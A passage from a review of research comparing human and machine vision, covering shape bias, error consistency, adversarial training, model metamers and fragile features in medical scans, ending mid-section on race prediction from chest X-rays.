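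Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each picture with a fixed set of measurements that no network had learned, and calculated how well those measurements separate the 16 categories:

J = (spread between categories) / (spread within categories)

The damage done by a manipulation is then 1 − J_after / J_before. For example, if J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. The researchers weakened texture by blurring and distorted shape with a warped grid, each at many strengths, and compared accuracy at equal damage. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, the opposite of the 2025 result.

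Jiang and colleagues also replaced both manipulations, so matching the damage may not explain the reversal. Before any matching, blurring already reduced accuracy more than warping did in four of the five networks, at the one pair of settings for which they list each network's accuracy. The ResNet-50, for example, kept 72.3% of its accuracy after warping and 64.1% after blurring. Blurring also weakens outlines, and it reduced one of their measures of shape to 57% of its original value. Their measurements also may not capture the information that people or networks need to tell the categories apart. They report no figures for people's accuracy. Their human data are brain recordings from eight people, which they used to test whether a network's features still predicted the brain's response after they altered the network's input.

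A ResNet-50 with basic training depends heavily on small-scale detail, and people depend on it much less. Researchers disagree about whether to call this detail texture or local shape. The whiskers and patches of nose that Springer and colleagues proposed as examples of non-robust features could count as either. Newer training methods have also brought some networks considerably closer to people, so on the current evidence it is too simple to say that people see shape and machines see texture.

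### Where vision-language models stand

Many current models combine an image network with a language model, and language seems to make them rely more on shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image networks relied mostly on texture in small cue-conflict images, while networks trained with guidance from language shifted clearly towards shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that a vision-language model doesn't simply inherit its preference for shape or texture from its image network, and that the wording of the question can change this preference in some models.

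The most recent comparison with people covers other cues. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, built seven kinds of conflict. One combines the coarse shading of one object with the fine detail of another, and another prints the name of one object across a picture of a different one. They collected ten human answers per image, from 54,122 people in all. These are the shares of answers that followed the first cue named in each column, for people and the four models that the researchers report in most detail:

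| | Coarse over fine detail | Foreground over background | Object over printed word | Left over right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.5% | 59.5% | 67.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 42.1% | 55.3% | 89.2% | 61.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 44.1% | 51.9% | 93.4% | 72.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60.4% | 54.4% | 56.7% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8% | 52.9% | 88.0% | 53.3% |

The first column matters most here because much of the evidence that ordinary networks use and people miss is in fine detail. All four models gave fine detail more weight than people did, and the two Gemma models preferred it to coarse shading. Beyond that, the models share no common profile, and they differ a good deal in whether they go by the object or the printed word.

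Gavrikov and colleagues found that the models followed instructions to go by the printed word more than 98% of the time, but followed instructions to go by the coarse shading only 57% to 68% of the time. The researchers then trained a few extra inputs for the image network without changing the model itself, which raised the figures for coarse or fine detail and for foreground or background to between 87% and 99%. The image networks therefore pick up the coarse shading, but a written instruction can't easily make the model use it.

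None of the seven conflicts sets shape against texture. All the models have downloadable weights, so the strongest commercial models may behave differently. The human figure for coarse shading depends on viewing conditions, since fine detail is harder to see on a small or distant screen.

### Counting shared mistakes

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on entirely different pictures. To compare their failures, one has to allow for chance, because two observers who are usually right will usually agree. Geirhos and two co-workers proposed a measure for this in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) and called it error consistency. It is Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement, applied to whether each answer was right or wrong:

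κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong. The share expected by chance is p_exp = p_A · p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B), where p_A and p_B are the two observers' accuracies.

If two observers are each right on 80 of 100 pictures and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64 pictures and both wrong on 4, so they agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. They then share 8 errors instead of 4, and each makes 12 errors that the other doesn't. A kappa of 1 would mean that they fail on exactly the same pictures, and a kappa of 0 that their errors overlap only by chance.

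Kappa doesn't take into account what the wrong answers were, so a person who mistakes a dog for a cat and a network that mistakes the same dog for a truck count as agreeing. Unequal accuracy also lowers the highest possible kappa. If a network is right on 95% of the pictures and a person on 80%, they can agree on at most 85%, and kappa can't exceed 0.35 even if the person misses every picture that the network misses.

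*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) turned the measure into a benchmark that researchers still use. Its 17 sets of altered pictures, drawn from 16 categories, include noisy, blurred and low-contrast photographs, sketches and silhouettes. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise. The best models of the time made different errors from people, and the best models still do. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) report an average kappa of 0.43 between two people. Between people and models, it was 0.26 for a very large vision transformer, 0.28 for a large version of CLIP and 0.31 for Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had adapted to classify pictures.

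*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculated confidence intervals for published error consistency values. It concluded that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that the measure is too noisy to tell one model from another.

### Mistakes on distorted pictures

Averaging over all distortions mixes pictures that people find easy with pictures that nobody can recognise. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts the benchmark's distortions by how much they lowered people's accuracy. It leaves out those that reduced people to guessing and compares 31 models with people on the rest. The data cover 14 types of distortion, with four people for each type and strength.

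People tended to fail on the same pictures as other people more than on the same pictures as almost any model. Under mild distortion, convolutional networks and vision-language models made more human-like errors than vision transformers, though the transformers were often more accurate. Under severe distortion, the transformers' errors were about as human-like as those of vision-language models, while error agreement (kappa) between people and convolutional networks fell almost to zero for blur and random noise.

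Xu and colleagues also looked only at pictures that both observers got wrong and measured how often they gave the same wrong answer. Under mild distortion, several models agreed with people almost as often as two people agreed with each other. Some of the same cues thus mislead people and machines, even though they often fail on different pictures. Four people per condition is a small sample, however, and the model families differ in training data as well as architecture. Most of the networks without language learned from ImageNet alone, whereas the vision-language models learned from much larger collections of captioned pictures. The researchers say they can't tell whether training data or architecture accounts for the differences.

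The direction of a mistake is also informative. For example, a network may often call cats "dog" but seldom call dogs "cat". In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) analysed about 83,000 human answers, and those of several groups of convolutional networks, to pictures with twelve types of distortion. For each of the 120 possible pairs of the 16 categories, they compared how often the first category was mistaken for the second with how often the second was mistaken for the first. If a network calls 20% of cats "dog" and 6% of dogs "cat", the difference is 0.14.

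That is about the average for the networks (0.141), compared with 0.042 for people, counting only pairs with some difference. Some difference appeared in 71.2% of the pairs for people and 53.5% for the networks. People's errors lean slightly one way or the other across many pairs of categories, while networks' errors lean one way in fewer pairs, but more strongly. The wrong categories that networks choose most often also change more from one distortion to the next than those that people choose.

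Caglar and colleagues found the same pattern in 15 newer models, including those that score best on error consistency. Training on distorted pictures didn't make networks more humanlike in this respect. It reduced the one-sidedness to 0.030 or less in two groups, slightly below the human level, but the errors still leaned one way in only 50% to 58% of the pairs.

The difference in strength is the more reliable result. It holds for every participant, with averages between 0.024 and 0.043, compared with 0.121 to 0.154 for ordinary networks and one of the groups trained on distorted pictures. The number of pairs is less reliable because it counts even tiny differences, and more answers from more people will produce more of them. Individual participants did have lower figures than the whole group, which the researchers attribute to the smaller number of trials. Nobody has comparable human data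 for more than 16 categories.

### How much is eyesight?

People may miss some of the evidence that networks use because it never reaches the parts of the brain that recognise objects. The eye blurs fine detail, and the early stages of vision filter out more of it, especially when a picture appears for only a fifth of a second.

Wolff and colleagues tested this by blurring the benchmark's pictures before showing them to networks, without retraining the networks. The CLIP model's kappa with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, and its shape bias rose from 60% to 96%, the same as people's. When the researchers searched for the filter that gave the highest kappa, the one they found also mostly removed fine detail and reached 0.38. A filter based on measurements of human sensitivity at 200 milliseconds reached 0.365.

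People score 0.43, so blurring closed about three-fifths of the gap between this model and people, a large effect for such a simple change. If blurring can turn a moderate shape bias into a human one, then the shape-bias score depends on how much detail an observer receives as well as on what the observer has learned. But the benchmark's brief exposures probably exaggerate the role of eyesight, since people can take in more detail when they have time to look.

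Blurring also lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as people's, but this can't be the main reason kappa rose. Matching accuracies allow a higher kappa, yet even with average accuracies of 78% and 72%, kappa could have reached 0.84, well above the 0.28 measured before blurring. The difference in accuracy may have mattered more for individual distortions.

### How much is the training goal?

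Imagen's high score needn't come from being trained to generate pictures. The score had suggested that people's vision might be more like a generator, which has to learn what whole pictures look like, than a classifier, which learns only which label goes with a picture. But Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When Wolff and colleagues shrank the pictures to the same size for CLIP, its kappa rose to 0.35, above Imagen's 0.31.

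Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, changed the goal while keeping the architecture and the data fixed. They trained networks to maximise

α · log p(x) + (1 − α) · log p(y | x)

apart from a factor that keeps the two terms at a similar scale. The first term rewards a network for giving real pictures x a high probability, and the second for predicting the correct label y. At α = 0 the network is an ordinary classifier, and at α = 1 it learns only what pictures look like. The researchers trained eleven networks between these extremes and compared them with people on six benchmarks.

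The most human-like network was always a mixed one, with α between 0.3 and 0.8. Error consistency was highest near the middle of the range, and the best mixed networks had a shape bias of nearly 70%. A network at the generative end never learns to predict labels, so it can't be expected to classify like a person. The comparison with the ordinary classifier at α = 0 is more informative, and it suggests that the goal matters when everything else stays the same. But the effect is limited, as the mixed networks still had lower error consistency than Imagen and another large image generator, both of which had far more training data. It's also uncertain how far any of these models is from people, since Chang Ortega and colleagues put the kappa between two people at 0.39 instead of 0.43.

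### How much is the data, or the test?

Training on repainted photographs shows that data can change which cue a network mainly relies on. The order of the training pictures may also matter. Infants see poorly at first, and *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports more shape-based vision in networks whose training imitates the development of human sight. There is less evidence that such training makes networks' mistakes more like people's. According to Wolff and colleagues, an earlier attempt to train networks on blurred pictures raised their error consistency with people only slightly, to well below 0.2. Such a network may adapt to blur and so fail on different pictures than people do, because people see the benchmark's pictures through the blur of their own eyes.

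Some apparent differences come from the way researchers choose the pictures. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment in which researchers cropped photographs step by step until most people could no longer recognise the object. The share of people who recognised it fell by 0.71 on average from one crop to a slightly smaller one, while the drop for machines was only 0.14. The original researchers inferred that human vision uses features that the machines lacked, but they had chosen the crops at the point where people fail. When others chose crops at the point where a network fails, the result reversed, with a large drop for the network and a small one for people.

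The error benchmark has a similar weakness. Wolff and colleagues describe its photographs as coming from ImageNet's training set, so many of the networks were trained on the undistorted originals with their correct labels, which the participants presumably had not seen. The networks may therefore have memorized some of the pictures that only people get wrong.

### How much is due to non-robust features?

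Nobody knows how much of the difference in errors comes from non-robust features, because no study has changed a network's use of them while holding everything else constant. These features should lower kappa, because a network that uses faint evidence people ignore will be right about some pictures that people get wrong, and will sometimes be misled where people are not. In the worked example with 100 pictures, the 12 errors only the network makes and the 12 only the person makes could all come from such features, but they could equally come from differences in eyesight, memory or training data.

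Blurring is the closest anyone has come to a test, but it doesn't separate the causes. It removes both robust fine detail, such as a strong, sharp outline, and non-robust fine detail, and it leaves coarse non-robust patterns in place. The increase from 0.28 to 0.37 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what non-robust features contribute.

A better test would compare a network that relies on non-robust features with one that does not, where both have the same architecture, training pictures, accuracy and sensitivity to fine detail. Adversarial training is the obvious way to make the second network, but it also lowers accuracy and makes a network rely more on coarse shading, and either change can alter kappa by itself. Caglar and colleagues did not include adversarially trained models in their study of one-sided errors, but they name them as a next step.

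## Does training against small perturbations give a model human features?

Adversarial training stops a network from relying on patterns that a small change can reverse, and people don't seem to rely much on such patterns either. This gives some reason to expect the network's features to roughly resemble people's, as does the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, in which perturbations made with a robust network changed people's answers. However, the network may still use robust patterns that people don't use, or fail to detect things that people find obvious.

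### Pictures made with robust networks

The gradient of the loss with respect to an image has one number per pixel value, so one can display it as a picture. For a standard network, the picture looks like static. Tsipras and colleagues found that for adversarially trained networks, the picture follows the object's edges and other parts that people notice. They suggested that choosing the set of allowed changes, Δ, well might be enough to train networks that align better with human perception.

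Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, used whole images instead of gradients. As Ilyas and colleagues did for their robust training set, they changed one photograph, say of a dog, until its activations in the network's second-to-last layer were close to those of another, say of a bird. The result still looked like the dog when the network was a standard ResNet-50, but looked like the bird when the ResNet-50 had been adversarially trained. With the adversarially trained network, the result also looked like the target photograph when the search started from random noise, and when the target showed something from a class the network had never learned.

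In another test, they picked a single activation in that layer and changed an image to make that activation as large as possible. With the robust network, something recognisable appeared in the image, and it was the same thing whichever image they started from. With the standard network, the image often hardly changed or filled up with abstract patterns.

The two-cluster model of Ilyas and colleagues helps explain the difference. In the earlier example, the class averages are +1 and −1 in direction A, and +0.1 and −0.1 in direction B, where values vary much less within each class. Suppose A is an animal's outline and B is a faint texture. Standard training gives B 40 times the weight of A, so a typical member of one class scores 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5 and a typical member of the other scores −5. The shortest change that raises the score from −5 to 5 has a length of 0.25 and is almost entirely along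 B. The outline's value changes from −1 to −0.994, which is too little for anyone to notice.

Adversarial training gives the two directions about equal weight. With both weights set to 1, the typical scores are 1.1 and −1.1, and the shortest change between them has length 1.56. This change moves the outline from −1 to 0.1, past the midpoint between the classes. It also moves the texture to 1.0, ten times its usual value, which suggests why images from robust networks look somewhat unnatural. A real network has a great many directions like B, and small steps along all of them at once look like static.

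Engstrom and colleagues measured something similar in real networks. Changes of limited L2 size to the starting photograph could bring the standard network's activations close to the target's, but the robust network required changes much larger than the perturbations it had trained on. The researchers compare the prior that adversarial training imposes to convolutional layers, which build in the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture.

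But more robustness doesn't always make gradients more meaningful. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared networks' gradients with a separate estimate of how an image would have to change to become more probable as a natural image. The resemblance grew with robustness up to an intermediate level and then declined. There was also little evidence from people at first. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) pointed out that claims about human-like robust networks rested mostly on visualisations, and called for tests with human subjects.

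### Metamers

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran such tests in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Vision scientists call two physically different stimuli metamers if people can't tell them apart. For example, two different mixtures of light can look like the same yellow because they have the same effect on the eye. A model metamer is an image that has the same effect on a network as some natural image.

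To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted it until its activations at a chosen layer matched those of, say, a photograph of a dog. Every later layer computes its output from that layer alone, so the later activations match too, and the network classifies the metamer as a dog. The researchers accepted a metamer only if its activations were far closer to the photograph's than those of two random training images are to each other. If the network discards only information that people also ignore, people should still recognise a dog in the metamer.

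People mostly did not recognize the metamers. Groups of about 20 people sorted metamers from ten image networks into 16 categories. Their accuracy was lower for metamers from later layers and close to guessing for the last ones, where many of the images looked like noise. The result was the same for sounds made from two speech networks. Training without labels made metamers from the last layers only a little easier to recognize, and training on repainted photographs, which had greatly raised a ResNet-50's shape bias, made no measurable difference.

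Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable to people for every image network the researchers tried, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. But people still recognised the late-layer metamers less well than natural photographs, even though choosing from only 16 categories makes the task easier.

The degree of robustness mattered surprisingly little to how well people recognised a network's metamers. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between the two was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two variants of AlexNet were about equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one much better. That variant smoothed its activations before downsampling them, while the other had a first stage modelled on the visual cortex. Something about adversarial training evidently makes a network's features more human, but robust accuracy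 is a poor measure of how human they are.

This isn't very surprising, because adversarial training penalises a network for changing its answer after a small change to the image, but not for giving the same answer to two images that people would call different things.

### Changes that a network misses

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied this second kind of failure in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. On MNIST and ImageNet, they could change what almost any image shows without changing the network's hidden activations. They partly attributed this to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. A plausible reason is that this loss is already low once a network has found enough evidence for the right label, so using the rest of the evidence would barely lower it.

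Adversarial training can make matters worse, as one image shows. A handwritten "1" from MNIST is a white vertical stroke on black, stored as 28 × 28 = 784 values between 0 and 1. Adding a white bar, 8 pixels long and 2 pixels thick, to the left of the top of the stroke changes 16 values from 0 to 1. The L2 distance from the original is then √16 = 4, and people read a "7". If the same distance is spread evenly over the whole image, each value changes by only 0.14, and people see a "1" on a slightly grainy background.

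A classifier that keeps its answer after every change of length 4 has to answer "1" for both images, so it passes the robustness test but gets the "7" wrong. A smaller limit on the change reduces the problem but may not remove it, because adding a bar half as bright is a change of only length 2, and the bar may still be clear enough to read.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested real classifiers, including some with a mathematical guarantee that no change within the budget could alter their answers. They found changes within the budget that altered the class according to human labellers but not the classifiers' answers. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to be robust within a norm were more vulnerable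 to such changes than undefended ones.

Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to features that are too robust. The lawn behind a dog could be an example, since it remains when someone edits the image to turn the dog into a cat. Training that penalizes a network for relying on fragile features may make it rely more on the lawn.

### How robust are the best networks?

RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, scores networks with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* compares its most robust networks with the most accurate ordinary ones:

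| | Budget | Robust network, under attack | Robust network, unmodified images | Best ordinary network, unmodified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Some figure captions in *VanillaBench* give the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 64%, but they conflict with its text. The last column overstates how much accuracy is lost by making a network robust, because the best ordinary networks also have better architectures and often more training data. When *VanillaBench* compared robust and standard versions of the same architecture, the robust versions were less accurate on unmodified images by an average of 8.5 percentage points on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

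*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) reports a higher figure, 76.6% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, without any adversarial training. But its network is partly random, so the attack has to average over repeated runs, 20 in this case, which makes this a different test from the one behind the table. Test methods matter a great deal in this field. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey, notes that when AutoAttack's creators re-examined more than 50 defended models, they found many overestimates of robustness of more than 10 percentage points.

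Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether larger networks and more data could close the gap. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images and fitted the results with

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E does not. The researchers let B and E depend on how realistic the artificial images were.

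The formula helped them train a network with 73.7% robust accuracy, a record at the time, using somewhat more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. It also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. An extrapolation over so many orders of magnitude is uncertain, and better training methods could change the figures. Still, given these estimates, scale alone is unlikely to solve the problem with current methods.

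### People on the same images

Bartoldson and colleagues then looked at the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which their best network failed under AutoAttack. Three members of the team tried to label the attacked images and averaged about 64% accuracy. If people labeled all of the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, close to the level at which the formula predicts that networks will stop improving.

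The study doesn't measure human robustness, because the attack was aimed at the network, and one that could be aimed at a particular person would presumably cause more mistakes. The study is more useful as a check on the test itself. The researchers classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. One image labelled "horse", for example, no longer looked like a horse to people.

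Even at 8/255, an attack sometimes changes an image so much that people see a different object, as with the "1" that became a "7". The benchmark then counts a network as wrong when it gives the same answer as people. This probably happens more often as networks improve, because attacks on robust networks must make changes that people can see. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%, so these images explain only part of the gap between the network and people.

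On the test given to the three people, GPT-4 named 44% of the 2,629 images correctly, far fewer than the people did, even though the attack was not designed for it either. Multimodal models do much worse when attacked directly, as the frequency experiments on vision-language models showed.

### Training on an infant's eyesight

People become robust without training against an attacker, so some researchers have tried to copy how human sight develops. Newborns see a blurred world with little contrast or colour. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of eyesight from birth to age 25 and filtered a network's training images to match. In one version, each pass through the data represented two months of life. The images started blurred and grey, with their weaker wave patterns removed, and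 gradually became normal.

On 1.5 million photographs of everyday things, a ResNet-50 trained this way reached a shape bias of 90%, compared with 34% after ordinary training. A milder version reached 70% and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network (65.0% against 63.0%). In a version with a shape bias of 85%, the contrast filter alone accounted for most of the change, giving 73%, while blur alone gave 41%. Using the same filters in random order had a weaker effect.

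The shape-bias score has the problems described earlier, but Lu and colleagues also tested their network on pictures of scenes whose parts together form the outline of an animal or object. The network identified the hidden shape in 36% of the pictures, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14% for a network trained on repainted photographs, which also has a high shape bias. These results are better evidence than the shape-bias score that the training changed how the network uses shape.

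The evidence on adversarial attacks is much weaker. Under the strongest PGD attack reported, accuracy rose from 11% to 39%, but the attack could change each pixel value by only 0.001 of its range. That is about a quarter of the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, and about a thirtieth of the usual budget on CIFAR-10. Adversarially trained networks did well against attacks of this kind. The network trained on infant-like images was about twice as accurate as they were under heavy random noise, and its training took less than a quarter of the computing time.

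Filtering out faint detail early in training seems to make a network use shapes more like people do, but nobody has shown that it protects the network against perturbations of the size attackers are normally allowed. A network can apparently become more like people in how it uses shapes while hardly becoming more robust to these attacks.

### What a norm can and can't describe

Training against norm-bounded attacks builds in the fact that changing every pixel value by a few steps seldom changes what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images are exceptions, but this holds for most pictures at the usual perturbation budgets. This constraint is enough to rule out many of the patterns that standard networks use and people don't, and it probably explains why the gradients and metamers of robust networks look more meaningful.

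People also disregard many large changes, and a norm doesn't distinguish these from changes that matter. Moving a photograph one pixel sideways alters the values along every sharp edge by far more than 8 steps, and hardly anyone would notice. Adversarial training on small perturbations doesn't cover such changes, and it made networks worse at recognising things in fog. According to *Auto-ART*, a benchmark called MultiRobustBench tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the most effective attack, accuracy fell below random guessing.

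The training also doesn't determine what a network does with images that aren't close to any training photograph. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to look for pictures that two robust ImageNet networks label differently, such as one that the first network confidently labels a lion and the second a container ship. They made 1,008 of these pictures using four networks, and 60 people chose between the two networks' labels.

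Each network agreed with people on 49% to 51% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The average across all four networks had to be about 50%, because the two networks compared on each picture always disagreed and exactly one of them matched each answer. A network whose boundaries matched people's could still have scored about 86%, with the others scoring lower. None did, even on pictures where all ten viewers gave the same answer.

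Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust networks that they hadn't used to make the pictures, which is a fairer comparison. These networks agreed with a given person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. More robust networks did not agree with people more often. The study included no standard networks, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that adversarial training brings networks somewhat closer to people. In earlier experiments on digits and CIFAR-10, which Reznik and colleagues cite, people tended to agree with the robust network when it disagreed with a standard one.

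Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, went further from natural photographs. They started with random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% sure that it showed, say, a cat. After many repetitions, they measured how widely the resulting images varied, using

(Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

where the λ are the variances along the images' main directions. If the images vary equally in 250 directions and not at all in the others, the result is 250. Real photographs of one CIFAR-10 class score about 10. The images that a standard network accepted scored about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and those for the most robust networks about 250. Only a few classes in the most robust networks gave pictures that people could recognise, among them a horse, a dog and a deer.

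The numbers depend partly on the search method. The search starts from noise, which varies in every direction, and stops as soon as the network is confident. If that takes only a tiny change, as with a standard network, the results are still almost pure noise. A high score may therefore show little more than that the network is easy to fool. But even the robust networks gave confident labels to many inputs that mean nothing to people.

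The same was true of CLIP, the network that matches pictures with captions. Salvatore and colleagues adjusted noise until CLIP gave it a similarity of 0.6 to a caption, about twice the score of a real cat photograph with a caption such as "an image of a cat". The results still looked like noise to people, whether the caption described a bedroom or was a string of random letters.

Reznik and colleagues suggest that networks might do better if they also learned what the members of each class look like, which would give them some guidance on images far from the training photographs. Chang Ortega and colleagues' mixed networks, which learned both to predict labels and to model whole pictures, offer some support for this. Another option is to replace the norm with a set of changes that people ignore, as Tsipras and colleagues' remark about Δ implies. Researchers would first have to find out from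 people which changes, including large ones, belong in the set. The set would also differ from picture to picture, since a bar that turns a "1" into a "7" may make no difference to an "8".

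## Does the finding hold in medical images and in text?

Almost all the evidence so far comes from photographs of everyday things, which people recognise without effort. Reading a medical scan takes years of training, and even experts may not know everything a scan contains. If a network uses a pattern doctors have never noticed, that pattern may be a new sign of disease, or it may only reflect which hospital's X-ray machine took the image.

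### Fragile patterns in scans

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. The images include microscope pictures of tissue, chest X-rays, ultrasound and CT scans.

For each task, the researchers took the training images that a standard convolutional network had classified correctly and perturbed them using 100 steps of PGD and an L-infinity budget of 4/255. They then trained a second network from scratch on the perturbed images. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, so that a network couldn't score well just by favouring the most common class.

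On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the second network reached 59.24% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, it reached 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. It was also well above chance on the other three tasks.

Mouton and colleagues conclude that non-robust features alone are enough for this accuracy. That is slightly too strong, because Goh found leakage from robust features when using random labels. If this leakage explained a quarter of the accuracy above chance on PathMNIST, roughly Goh's lower bound for CIFAR-10, non-robust features would still account for about 36 of the 48 points. Mouton and colleagues also assume that a specialist would see the altered scans as unchanged but mislabelled, but they didn't check this with any specialists.

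They then trained networks that should rely mainly on robust features. Their version of adversarial training, called TRADES, minimises

L(f(x), y) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second measures how far the attack δ moves the network's output probabilities, and β, here 5, sets how much that counts. To test distribution shift, the researchers used copies of the test images with changed contrast, random noise, blur, JPEG compression and other corruptions. These are the results for PathMNIST and for OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans:

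| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, original images | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| PathMNIST, corrupted images | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| PathMNIST, under attack | 0% | 57.45% |
| OctMNIST, original images | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| OctMNIST, corrupted images | 27.72% | 60.90% |
| OctMNIST, under attack | 0% | 59.00% |

Across the five tasks, discouraging non-robust features lowered performance on the original images by 2 to 12 percentage points. It raised performance on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points on every task except PneumoniaMNIST. On that task, even the network trained only on the mislabelled images performed well on corrupted images, so a pattern that an attacker can easily reverse doesn't necessarily fail under other changes.

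Mouton and colleagues attribute the losses on corrupted images to non-robust features. But adversarial training also makes a network rely more on coarse shading, which helps with some corruptions and hurts with others, and an average over all corruptions doesn't show these differences. The corruptions are also artificial, and scans from another hospital would be a better test. The researchers used a single architecture and shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes much of the detail a radiologist would look at. They repeated the main comparison with a perturbation budget of 8/255, however, and found the same trends.

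### Race in chest X-rays

A pattern can be invisible to people without being easy to destroy. For example, nobody can judge by eye whether a bone is 3% wider than average, but changing every pixel slightly won't make the bone narrower. The best-known cases of networks finding something unexpected in scans involve patterns that experts didn't know about, but those cases don't show whether the patterns are fragile.

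Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues reported in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays. They measured performance with the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. An AUC of 0.97 for Black patients means that, for a randomly chosen Black patient and a randomly chosen patient who is not Black, the network gives the Black patient the higher score 97% of the time.

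On chest X-rays, the AUC was between 0.94 and 0.99 when the training and test images came from the same dataset, and at least 0.91 when they came from different datasets. On mammograms, it was 0.81. Radiologists do no better than chance at this task, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*.

Gichoya and colleagues tested several possible explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Removing the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, left the AUC at about 0.95. But after training on data with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUC was only 0.75, and the paper's main text doesn't explain the drop.

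Attempts to find the cue in one part of the image also failed. In most cases the networks did almost as well with a ninth of the X-ray as with the whole. They did better than chance on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, and they still did well after a high-pass filter removed so much detail that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell the picture was an X-ray.

The AUC was 0.74 to 0.80 on images with added noise and 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred ones, so neither change fully removed the cue. But a cue that survives random noise may not survive a change chosen to fool the network, and Gichoya and colleagues did not attack their networks. Even a successful attack would show only that the network relied on something fragile. A better test would be to train a network adversarially to predict race. If its AUC stayed high under attack, at least part of the cue would be robust.

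### What the networks may have found

Later work, cited in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026), helps explain the result. In 2023, Burns and co-workers predicted race from a histogram of an X-ray's grey levels, which records how many pixels have each brightness but not where they are. In 2024, Lotter found that technical settings, such as the direction from which the X-ray was taken, contribute a lot to the prediction.

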